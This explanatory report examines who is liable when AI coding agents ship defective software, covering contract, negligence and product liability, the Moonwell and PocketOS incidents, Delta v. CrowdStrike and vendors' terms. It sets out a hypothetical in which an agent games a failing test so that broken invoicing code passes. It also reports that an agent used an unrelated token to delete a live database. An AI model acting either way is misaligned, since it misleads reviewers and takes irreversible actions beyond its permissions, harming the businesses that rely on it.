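# Who bears liability when autonomous coding agents ship defective software

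## How a coding agent's mistake becomes someone's loss

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Devin. Businesses use them to build and repair programs that handle payments, records and machinery. Some of those programs fail, and someone loses money or suffers other harm. The law, a contract or an insurance policy then determines whether that person bears the loss alone or can pass it on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents going wrong, notes that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents. Courts and companies therefore rely on older rules about broken promises, carelessness and defective products.

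### From instruction to release

The work usually starts with an instruction in plain language, such as a description of a bug. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The host program gathers the relevant source files into the text that the AI model reads. The model makes a plan, writes or edits code, and has the host program run commands. The system then builds and tests the software. Error messages and failing tests go back to the model, which revises the code and tries again, often many times. At the end the agent typically opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it is merged into the main body of code. Some agents also put the software into service themselves.

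Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy for coding agents, from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person approves each set of edits. At level 3, the agent also runs commands while a person supervises the session, and at level 4, the person sees only the finished result. A level 5 agent starts maintenance work unprompted, within policies people have set. The same product can run at level 2 in one company and at level 4 in another, so the business using it partly decides how closely to supervise it.

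Several checks are meant to catch defects before the agent's code reaches the public. Automated tests run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They run while the agent works and usually again when it opens the pull request. In code review, a person, or increasingly another AI system, reads the change before it merges. Security scans search the code for known kinds of weakness. After the merge, a cautious business may release the new version to a small share of users first so that it can withdraw the software if something breaks.

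The evidence for human review, which sounds the most reassuring of these, is mixed. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, conducted long before coding agents existed, in which only 14 per cent concerned defects and twice as many suggested improvements to the code. Review does seem to help when people take part in it, since in three open-source projects the components whose changes drew little discussion had more defects after release. But an approval records only that someone with authority approved the change, not what that person read or understood.

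The approval doesn't always come from a person, either. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents and found that two require a human action before a merge, a third only recommends one, and the fourth can approve changes itself below a risk threshold the user sets.

### Honest mistakes and gamed checks

Defective software can pass its checks in two ways. In the first, the agent makes an honest mistake that the checks miss. Suppose a firm tells an agent to fix an invoicing program that leaves the last item off every bill. A test gives the program an invoice with items of $40, $35 and $25, and fails because the program returns $75 instead of $100. The agent could correct the sum, so that the test passes, but introduce a rounding error that appears only on invoices in yen, which no test covers.

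Or the agent could leave the sum alone and either change the test to expect $75 or add a line that returns $100 whenever those three items appear. The failing test now passes, the pull request looks finished, and the firm keeps underbilling everyone. Making a check pass without doing the work it is meant to verify is called gaming the check. Tests of AI models have found gaming at widely differing rates. The term implies nothing about what the agent wanted, and an edit to a test is not proof of gaming, because tests sometimes contain errors that need correcting.

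This difference affects who could have prevented the harm. In the yen case, the test report was accurate about what it covered, and a more careful firm would have written another test. In the $75 case, the report is misleading, and a reviewer who relies on it may approve the change in good faith. A firm that reads every altered test might still catch the problem, but the company that trained the model had an earlier chance to make such behaviour rarer.

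### The parties and what they can lose

The chain starts with the vendor, the company that supplies the agent. Often there are two vendors: a model developer such as Anthropic, which trains the underlying AI model, and a tool maker such as Cursor, which builds the product around a model. The deployer is the business that uses the agent to make software and then runs, sells or releases the result. A customer has a contract with the deployer for that software. A third party has no contract with the deployer or the vendor but still suffers harm, like a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot because of a fault in its software. One company can have more than one of these roles, as when a vendor uses its own agent to write its products.

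Because so many parties are involved, each can blame another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes liability for failed AI code as spread among the developer who prompted the agent, the organisation that deployed it and the creators of the model, and argues that uncertainty over who is liable holds back adoption in industries where failure is most serious. The developer is normally an employee, and the law generally holds employers liable for their employees' carelessness, so disputes are mainly between companies.

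Liability depends as much on the kind of loss as on who caused it. Faulty software in an infusion pump can injure a patient. A faulty temperature controller can ruin a warehouse of frozen food, which is property damage. A faulty clean-up script can delete a company's records, and legal systems differ on whether lost data counts as damaged property. The underbilled invoices are a fourth kind, pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Much business software can cause little other harm, and the law offers the least protection against this kind of loss.

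### Three routes to compensation

A customer whose software fails can claim in contract that the deployer broke its promise about what the software would do, and the deployer can try the same against the vendor. The claimant can recover pure economic loss and usually need not show that anyone was careless. But the party that drafts the agreement can disclaim promises or cap what the other side can recover. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently give the user both ownership of the code the tool produces and responsibility for its correctness. A third party has no agreement, so it generally cannot claim in contract.

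Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it needs no contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person or firm would have done, and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates. An agent is not a legal person, so the claimant must show that a company was careless. For example, a deployer might have released code without testing it, or a vendor might have known that its agent gamed tests and sold it without a warning. To prove either, the claimant needs evidence of what happened inside the company and some standard of reasonable practice, in a field where practice changes every few months. In the United States, the economic loss rule also generally bars negligence claims for pure economic loss.

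Under strict liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts developed the rule for manufactured goods, and whether software counts as a "product" has long been disputed. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 includes software and AI systems in the definition, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Agents of Chaos* reports that legal scholars see product liability for defective design as one way to hold the developers of AI agents liable, and expect the cost to push developers towards safer designs. The same scholars propose a less familiar remedy, unjust enrichment, under which a court would make a company give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense.

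### The Moonwell loss of February 2026

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain, without a bank. A borrower deposits one crypto-asset as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral in exchange, at the price the system reports. This is called liquidation, and trading bots watch constantly for chances to do it. The system depends on its oracle, the component that supplies the price of each asset.

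One of those assets is cbETH, a token that the exchange Coinbase issues against the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. Its dollar price takes one multiplication:

cbETH price in dollars = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH) ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

On 15 February, Moonwell carried out a routine upgrade to its oracles. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) traces a fault in the upgrade to one entry in a configuration file. The entry should have named a combined price source that multiplies two numbers to get a price in dollars, but it named the source for only the first number, 1.12. The lending program read that number as the dollar price, so an asset worth about $2,200 appeared to be worth $1.12.

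Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed $10,000. The system now valued the deposit at $11.20, so a bot could repay $11.20 of the debt and take all 10 tokens, leaving a debt of nearly $10,000 with no collateral behind it. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH this way. Rekt's *Moonwell*, a detailed account on a site that covers crypto failures, reports that some users also exploited the error by putting up trivial collateral to borrow cbETH at the false price. Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and stopped nearly all new borrowing. Liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, which took five days in total. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, citing Moonwell's post-mortem, reports that nobody could bypass this process.

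The service was left with about $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans no longer secured by any collateral. The borrowers lost more. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) gives a net loss of about $2.68 million for some 181 borrowers, counting the collateral they lost minus the debt that the liquidators repaid for them. The two sums should not be added together, because where a borrower never repays the remaining debt, part of that borrower's loss has moved to the lending service.

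The case became famous because the record of the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, as co-author. According to ForkLog, Pashov, an auditor who checks blockchain programs for flaws, posted that Claude ["wrote vulnerable code"].

 

The evidence for that is weaker than the post suggests. The edits that Rekt credits to Claude are other repairs in the same change, such as removing an unused import and tightening a test to reject negative prices. None of them is the faulty entry, and a co-author line does not show who wrote which part. Even the tightened test checked only that the price was above zero, so it would not have caught the erroneous price of $1.12.

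Reviewers and voters also missed the error. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about the price source. Human reviewers approved the change, and holders of Moonwell's tokens backed it with 99.1 per cent of the votes cast. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy pointed out that an ordinary automated test would have caught the mistake whoever made it, but that Moonwell had no test of whether a price was plausible. Pashov softened his criticism of the model because even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project for testing too little, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

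The checks missed this error, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude altered a test to hide it or wrote code to get around one. Moonwell's history also suggests a problem with its own checks. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) lists four pricing failures between October 2025 and August 2026 and links only the February one to AI-written code.

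In the terms used above, Anthropic was the model developer, Moonwell the deployer, and the borrowers were roughly customers. Their loss was financial, though a lawyer might argue that the seized tokens were property. A negligence claim against Moonwell could rest on the missing price test and the two pricing failures of the previous autumn. A claimant suing Anthropic would first have to show that the company's model produced the faulty entry.

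Moonwell's team proposed a repayment funded only by the deployer's side. If the token holders agreed, borrowers would share about $310,000 from a treasury immediately and receive the remaining $2.37 million or so from future revenue over up to twelve months. Any money a borrower didn't claim in that time would lapse.

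## The case for holding the business that ships the software responsible

Moonwell's repayment plan drew only on funds from the deployer's side. One view of liability would have the deployer's side pay whenever software fails, whoever or whatever wrote the faulty line. On this view, a coding agent is a tool, like a spreadsheet, and the business that uses it is responsible for what the tool produces.

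The main argument for this view is that the deployer controls how the software is made and released. It chooses the agent, decides how much the agent may do without approval, and sets the requirements. It also knows what the software is for, which the vendor usually doesn't, since the same agent may write both payroll systems and games. The deployer decides when the software is ready to release, and could have held it back for another test. If it must pay for failures, it has a reason to take care over each of these decisions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) makes this argument about AI in general, saying that companies have a reason to invest in safety if they face liability for careless design, testing or deployment, and that immunity removes that reason.

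The deployer also takes the profit from the software, including whatever it saved by having an agent write it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill the committee was analysing, argued that those who reap the benefits of AI must accept the risks. That argument applies to vendors too, since they earn money from the agent. Holding the deployer responsible is also more practical, because a customer knows which business it bought the software from but probably doesn't know which agent wrote it. The deployer can compensate the customer and then try to recover the money from the vendor, although vendors' terms mostly leave responsibility for the code with the agent's user.

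The comparison with a spreadsheet is imperfect because a coding agent can choose its own steps and change a test so that defective code passes. But employees can do both, and employers still pay for the harm that employees carelessly cause at work. Someone who thinks of the agent as a junior programmer can therefore reach the same conclusion as someone who thinks of it as a tool. The employee analogy is also inexact, because an employer's liability normally requires showing that the employee was at fault, and it is unclear what fault would mean for a program.

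### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put part of this view into law. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include any coding agent. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

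Suppose the firm in the earlier invoicing example sold its program to a wholesaler after the agent had gamed the failing test. If the wholesaler sued in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still dispute that the fault caused the wholesaler's loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or present evidence that someone else, such as the vendor, was partly to blame.

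The version before the committee in June 2025 contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked for clarity, objecting that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted text expressly allows evidence on all three.

Foreseeability could become the main dispute in a case about gaming. The deployer will say that it had no reason to expect an agent to alter a test. That argument weakens as evidence of gaming accumulates, and it may not be available to a deployer that has already caught its own agent altering tests.

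AB 316 probably changes little in practice. The committee's analysis identified no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and Baker Botts, a law firm, thinks courts were likely to reject the argument anyway. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. The statute's ban on this defense covers both companies that develop AI and those that use it, so it does not settle whether the deployer or the vendor is liable.

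### Air Canada's chatbot

The committee's only example of a defendant trying the argument came from Canada. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

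In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

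The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies. It based this on findings that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not simply on the airline's ownership of the chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

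The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. It does not bind any court, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt also relied on a statement from the chatbot, whereas a software customer relies on the program itself. The contract could also have changed the result. Air Canada said that its tariff, the document with the terms for its flights, protected it, but the tribunal rejected this defence as unproved because the airline never produced the relevant part. A software seller would probably produce the contract terms it relied on.

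### Warranties

In the United States, the usual starting point for software contracts is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Courts have often applied it to packaged software. They are less consistent about custom programming and software that customers use online by subscription, which may count as services and fall under the general law of contract.

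A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Under Article 2, a seller gives an express warranty by making a factual claim that becomes part of the bargain, such as a statement that a program adds up every item on an invoice, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". If the seller regularly deals in goods of that kind, the law also adds an implied warranty of merchantability, which requires the goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. It adds an implied warranty of fitness if the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller to choose something suitable.

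The customer doesn't have to find out who wrote the code. A program that leaves the last item off every bill breaches the warranty whether a person or an agent made a mistake or an agent gamed the test. The wholesaler could claim the difference in value between the program it should have received and the one it got. It could also claim consequential damages, which cover further losses that the seller had reason to foresee and the buyer could not reasonably have prevented. If the program cost $30,000 a year and the wholesaler can no longer collect $400,000 for goods it failed to bill, it could claim most or all of that $400,000 under the default rules.

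### Disclaimers and caps

Business software contracts usually change the default rules. A seller can exclude the implied warranty of merchantability by naming it, and can exclude the warranty of fitness in writing. Written exclusions must be conspicuous, which is why many contracts print them in capital letters. Selling the program "as is" normally removes both warranties. An express promise is harder to cancel in the small print, because a court will disregard a disclaimer that it can't reasonably reconcile with the promise.

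Sellers therefore tend to word their promises cautiously. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, told investors in June 2026 that it typically promises that its cloud services will perform consistently with general industry standards and materially match its online help pages. A program can contain many faults and still meet both conditions. CrowdStrike's contracts generally include an indemnity too, but it covers claims that the company's products infringe someone's intellectual property.

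Contracts also restrict what the customer can recover after a breach. The seller may offer only a repair or a refund, exclude consequential damages and cap its liability, often at a year's fees. Article 2 permits such limits unless they are unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and courts rarely find them so in a deal between two companies. If the seller never repairs the program, the customer may regain its other remedies, though courts disagree about whether these include consequential damages. Under typical terms, the wholesaler could recover at most $30,000 of its $400,000 loss.

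The Washington Supreme Court enforced a limit of this kind in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000). A construction company had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million lower than the company intended. Other customers had already run into the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. The court still held the construction company to the licence, which limited its damages to the fees it had paid.

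### The economic loss rule and gross negligence

A customer whose losses exceed the contract's liability cap may sue for negligence instead, but the economic loss rule largely prevents this. If two businesses agreed that the buyer would bear a risk, and the price reflected that, a court usually won't let the buyer shift the risk back to the seller by presenting a breach of contract as negligence.

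The rule also limits claims by strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for income they lost because of a leak. The California Supreme Court rejected the claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The court was partly concerned that a single accident can cause financial losses across a whole region, with no obvious way to decide who should be compensated. A failure in widely used software raises the same problem on a larger scale.

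Most states recognise several exceptions to the rule, though the details vary. The rule does not cover injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself, so the owner of a warehouse full of spoiled food could still sue for negligence. A customer can usually sue over fraud that persuaded it to sign the contract. Many states also allow claims for negligent misrepresentation against businesses that supply information for others to rely on. A deployer that shows customers an agent's test results as proof of quality might face such a claim if the agent had gamed the tests. A claim may also survive if the defendant broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the duty not to enter other people's computers without permission.

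Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care. Georgia law defines it roughly as failing to take the care that even an inattentive person of common sense would take. Courts in many states, including Georgia, refuse to enforce a contract term that excuses gross negligence, so a customer that can prove it may escape the liability cap. Proving it does not automatically defeat the economic loss rule, however.

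### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest current test of these rules concerns CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a Falcon update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines says it cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting 1.3 million people's journeys, and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike resembles a deployer because it released the software. Delta was its customer, and Delta's passengers were third parties.

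Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) gives the calculation as $550 million in losses minus $50 million saved on fuel. Delta also wants punitive damages.

The central allegation in Delta's lawsuit is that CrowdStrike barely tested the update. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta complains that the company skipped routine quality checks and did not release the update in stages, which might have exposed the fault before it reached most customers. Delta says a trial on one computer would have revealed the error. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft criticised Delta for how it handled the outage and for refusing their help. American and United were nearly back to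 normal within three days, while Delta took five.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss and let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. She cited the allegation about the single computer and a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". A claim of computer trespass also survived. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. The judge also kept a narrow part of the fraud claim, about a promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers.

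But the judge dismissed the fraud claims about statements made before Delta and CrowdStrike signed their contract on 30 June 2022, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The judge was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She described the companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule.

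At this stage a Georgia judge may dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling does not mean that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap any damages on the surviving claims in the single-digit millions. Even $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Delta claims. Much of the case's value may therefore depend on whether Delta can prove gross negligence or another wrong that the cap does not cover. In its June 2026 report to investors, CrowdStrike said that discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, was still going on.

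Delta's argument might be harder for a customer to use against a deployer whose agent gamed a check. Delta says that CrowdStrike barely tested its update, whereas the invoicing firm ran its tests and they passed. A court would probably hesitate to call the firm's conduct an extreme lack of care unless the firm knew that the agent was prone to gaming checks or ignored plain signs of it. The wholesaler could therefore have a weaker claim for gross negligence than the customer of a firm that ran no tests, even though the wholesaler's program is just as faulty.

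It is unclear whether any court has yet published a judgment about a defect that a coding agent introduced. *Moffatt* was about a chatbot's advice, and Delta's complaint is about poor testing, not AI-written code. Such a judgment might also be hard to find, because business disputes often settle or go to private arbitration, and a judge deciding a warranty claim need not record what wrote the program. Until there is a clear example, lawyers have to reason from cases about other kinds of failure.

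### How much the responsible business pays

One group of passengers sued CrowdStrike over the outage for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The court held that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is a software company. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. That reasoning is specific to air travel, but a shopkeeper who lost a day's sales when a bank's computers crashed would probably have faced the economic loss rule instead.

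Other passengers sued Delta. A judge allowed some of their claims to continue but dismissed those of four plaintiffs under federal law, according to Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025). One of the four, John Brennan, had missed a $10,000 anniversary cruise with his wife. He says Delta offered him $219.45.

The failure was still expensive for CrowdStrike. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, records about $178 million in incident-related expenses over two financial years, net of insurance. The company recorded another $18 million in the three months to April 2026. Little of this seems to have reached customers as damages. CrowdStrike says its settlement offers to customers are immaterial in amount and fully covered by insurance, though it separately gave customers packages of commercial concessions.

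The outage illustrates the main difficulty with relying on the deployer. A business can be legally responsible and still owe very little, because its contract limits what customers can claim and the economic loss rule stops most of them from suing in tort instead. Holding the deployer responsible works better for physical harm. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to the deployer's contractual limit, and the economic loss rule does not apply to bodily injury, so the pedestrian can claim the full loss by proving carelessness.

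Defenders of the present rules reply that customers accepted these terms and could have bargained for better ones. A buyer can ask for a higher cap, an exception for gross negligence or a promise to release updates in stages, and the seller can charge more in return. It may also be cheaper for the customer to buy insurance, since it knows far better than the seller what a day without its computers would cost. United Airlines had such insurance, and Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid for its losses from the outage and that United is suing an eighth for a $5 million share.

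This is a reasonable answer for a large company that understands the risk. Delta had lawyers and buying power, and still signed a contract with a liability cap. That alone doesn't show whether it preferred a lower price to better protection or found that every supplier offered similar terms.

Bargaining is harder when an agent wrote the software. The customer may not know that an agent was involved, how closely anyone supervised it or whether it altered the tests. The deployer may not know about altered tests either, and two companies can't set a sensible price for a risk that neither has noticed. A small business that clicks "I agree" on standard terms usually can't negotiate. Third parties, such as Delta's passengers in CrowdStrike's case, have no contract to negotiate.

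## What the contracts for AI coding tools say

A deployer that loses money through an agent's mistake, or has to compensate a customer for one, may try to recover the money from the vendor. Its chances depend mainly on a contract that the vendor wrote.

### Treude's comparison of nine tools

Treude began with a published list of 90 AI coding assistants, added tools from industry surveys and kept those with public terms. This produced 14 documents for nine tools, in the versions online on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by ownership, responsibility for errors, the vendor's use of data, and whether the wording accounted for work that a user delegates to an agent. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

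The terms of all nine tools make the user responsible for the code, but the wording differs. OpenAI's users own the output but must evaluate its accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". GitHub makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Google lets users keep their rights in their content and adds standard disclaimers. Replit accepts no liability for accuracy and warns that its AI may write erroneous code.

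The vendors differ more over who pays when an outsider sues. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform, and JetBrains requires them to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. OpenAI promises its enterprise customers some protection against claims over output. Of the terms Treude read, OpenAI's dated from January 2026, Replit's from August 2025, Google's general terms from May 2024, and GitHub's two documents from October 2024 and April 2025.

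Treude's study is a better guide to the terms an individual accepts than to the contracts a large deployer signs. For Anthropic, he read the consumer terms and the usage policy but not the commercial terms, and for Cursor he read the standard terms but not the agreement for companies. His only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer was a 2023 service level agreement.

### Anthropic's and Cursor's terms

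The contract that applies depends on how someone buys the tool. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, are for individuals. According to Anthropic, they also govern Claude Code when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, so a freelancer who sells software may be working under consumer terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses and to developers who connect their own programs to its models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the commercial terms to 17 June 2025.

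Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, also has two contracts. Its *Terms of Service* apply unless the user's company has accepted its *Master Services Agreement*. Neither document is dated, but the agreement lists SpaceXAI as an affiliate and appears under a notice that Cursor is now Grok Build, so its wording is probably from late 2026.

| Clause | Claude, consumer | Claude, commercial | Cursor, standard | Cursor, business |
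|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the code | User | Business | User | Business |
| Duty to review | User must confirm accuracy independently | Business must evaluate output, with human review where appropriate | User evaluates suggestions and bears all risks | Business evaluates all risks |
| Warranty | None | None on the quality of the service or code | None | The tool will substantially match its documentation; none on the code |
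| Liability cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Vendor's indemnity to user | None | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |
| User's indemnity to vendor | Claims related to any use, including products built with the service | Claims about the business's inputs or prohibited uses | Claims from misuse, breach of the terms or law, or infringing inputs | Claims from infringing data or use that breaches the agreement |

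The business contracts are more generous to customers than the consumer ones, particularly on indemnities. Suppose a freelancer uses Claude Code on a Max plan to write a program that injures someone, and the injured person sues Anthropic. Under the consumer terms, Anthropic could ask the freelancer to pay its legal costs and any damages, because the freelancer's indemnity covers products built with the service. A business on the commercial terms gives a much narrower indemnity.

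The consumer terms also exclude all damages, including direct ones, before they set a cap. The cap therefore matters only if a court refuses to enforce the full exclusion. Some places do not allow such broad disclaimers, and European law restricts them.

A company with enough buying power may get better terms. In Anysphere's business agreement, a negotiated order form overrides the standard text wherever the two conflict. A bank could in principle use the order form to obtain a higher liability cap or a promise about the quality of the code. Published terms do not show how often vendors agree to such changes.

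### How a liability cap works

A liability cap limits what a claimant can recover but doesn't guarantee that amount. The claimant must first show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, which is difficult when the vendor has promised almost nothing about the code. The claimant must then set aside any losses the contract excludes, and the cap applies only to the rest.

Suppose the firm with the faulty invoicing program has paid its vendor $1,000 a month for the past year, on terms like Anthropic's commercial ones. Its customer, the wholesaler, has lost $400,000. The firm owes the wholesaler only $30,000 because its own contract caps its liability, and it spends another $20,000 repairing the program.

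The firm now wants $50,000 from the vendor. The vendor would argue that the $30,000 payment is a consequential loss, which the contract excludes. If that argument succeeds, the firm has $20,000 of direct loss left to claim. The cap reduces this to the last 12 months' fees:

most the firm can recover = the smaller of $20,000 and (12 × $1,000) = $12,000

The total loss is $420,000, made up of the wholesaler's $400,000 and the $20,000 repair. The vendor bears $12,000 of it, less than 3 per cent. The firm bears $38,000 and the wholesaler $370,000. These figures also assume that the firm can prove a breach. If it can't, the vendor pays nothing and the firm bears $50,000.

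The cap depends on what the deployer has spent, not on the harm the software could do. If the firm had subscribed only a month before the failure, the cap would be $1,000. Two firms that pay the same fees have the same cap, even if one writes games and the other writes payroll software for a hospital.

The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and it has no stated exception for gross negligence. But it applies only as far as the law allows, so in many states a customer who proves gross negligence could still recover more than the cap. It also doesn't limit what an injured person who isn't party to the contract could recover from Anthropic.

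Other clauses discourage small claims. Anthropic's business customers must take disputes to private arbitration and cannot join a class action. Anysphere also prohibits class actions and requires users to sue in one of two Texas counties, generally within two years for state-law claims and one year for federal claims. Because claims are capped at six months' subscription fees, few firms would hire a lawyer in Texas to pursue one.

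### What vendors' indemnities cover

The indemnities that vendors have advertised to business customers cover infringement of other people's rights, not defective code. Anthropic will defend a business customer, and pay any resulting judgment, if an outsider alleges that the customer's paid use of the service or the resulting output violates intellectual property rights. Anthropic may therefore have to pay if a competitor says that the invoicing program copies its code, but the indemnity does not apply if the wholesaler says that the program adds up invoices wrongly.

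Anysphere makes a similar promise in its business agreement but not in its standard terms. Neither company applies its liability cap to the indemnity. A vendor could therefore owe millions of dollars if its tool copies someone else's function, but only a year's fees if the tool writes a function that corrupts a customer's accounts.

Anthropic's protection does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes to the output, the customer's own inputs, or the combination of the output with technology from elsewhere. It also excludes claims over patented inventions contained in the output. The exclusions for changes and combinations could matter often, because developers usually edit an agent's code and combine it with other software.

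Anysphere withdraws the indemnity for generated code if the customer has disabled or evaded a content filter or another safety system, or should have known that the code was likely to infringe someone's rights. It may be hard to say what a customer should have known about code that none of its staff have read. Treude found that OpenAI similarly excludes from its indemnity enterprise customers who disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions of its services.

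In late 2023, Anthropic followed Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering customers protection against copyright claims, generally not including users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Vendors likely focus on intellectual property rather than defects because the cost of a defect varies enormously with what the software does, which the vendor often doesn't know. This explanation is more likely than one based on vendors' control of training data. That control makes them better placed than their customers to judge the risk of copying, but the same could be said of the risk that an agent will game tests, which also depends partly on training.

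### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

An incident in April 2026 shows how these terms might work after a serious failure. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database. Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software on its own infrastructure, hosted the database.

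On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. The agent looked for a token, a password-like code that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. The agent used it to delete the live database with a single command, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

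Railway stored the ordinary backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but both companies' accounts of the commands and permissions don't depend on it.

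This was a harmful action by an agent, not a defect in software that PocketOS had shipped. The agent was not gaming a check, and there was no release at which a reviewer could have stopped it. The incident is still relevant because the vendors' terms cover both kinds of harm. For example, a single sentence in Anysphere's clause on running code automatically puts the risk of both software defects and data loss on the customer.

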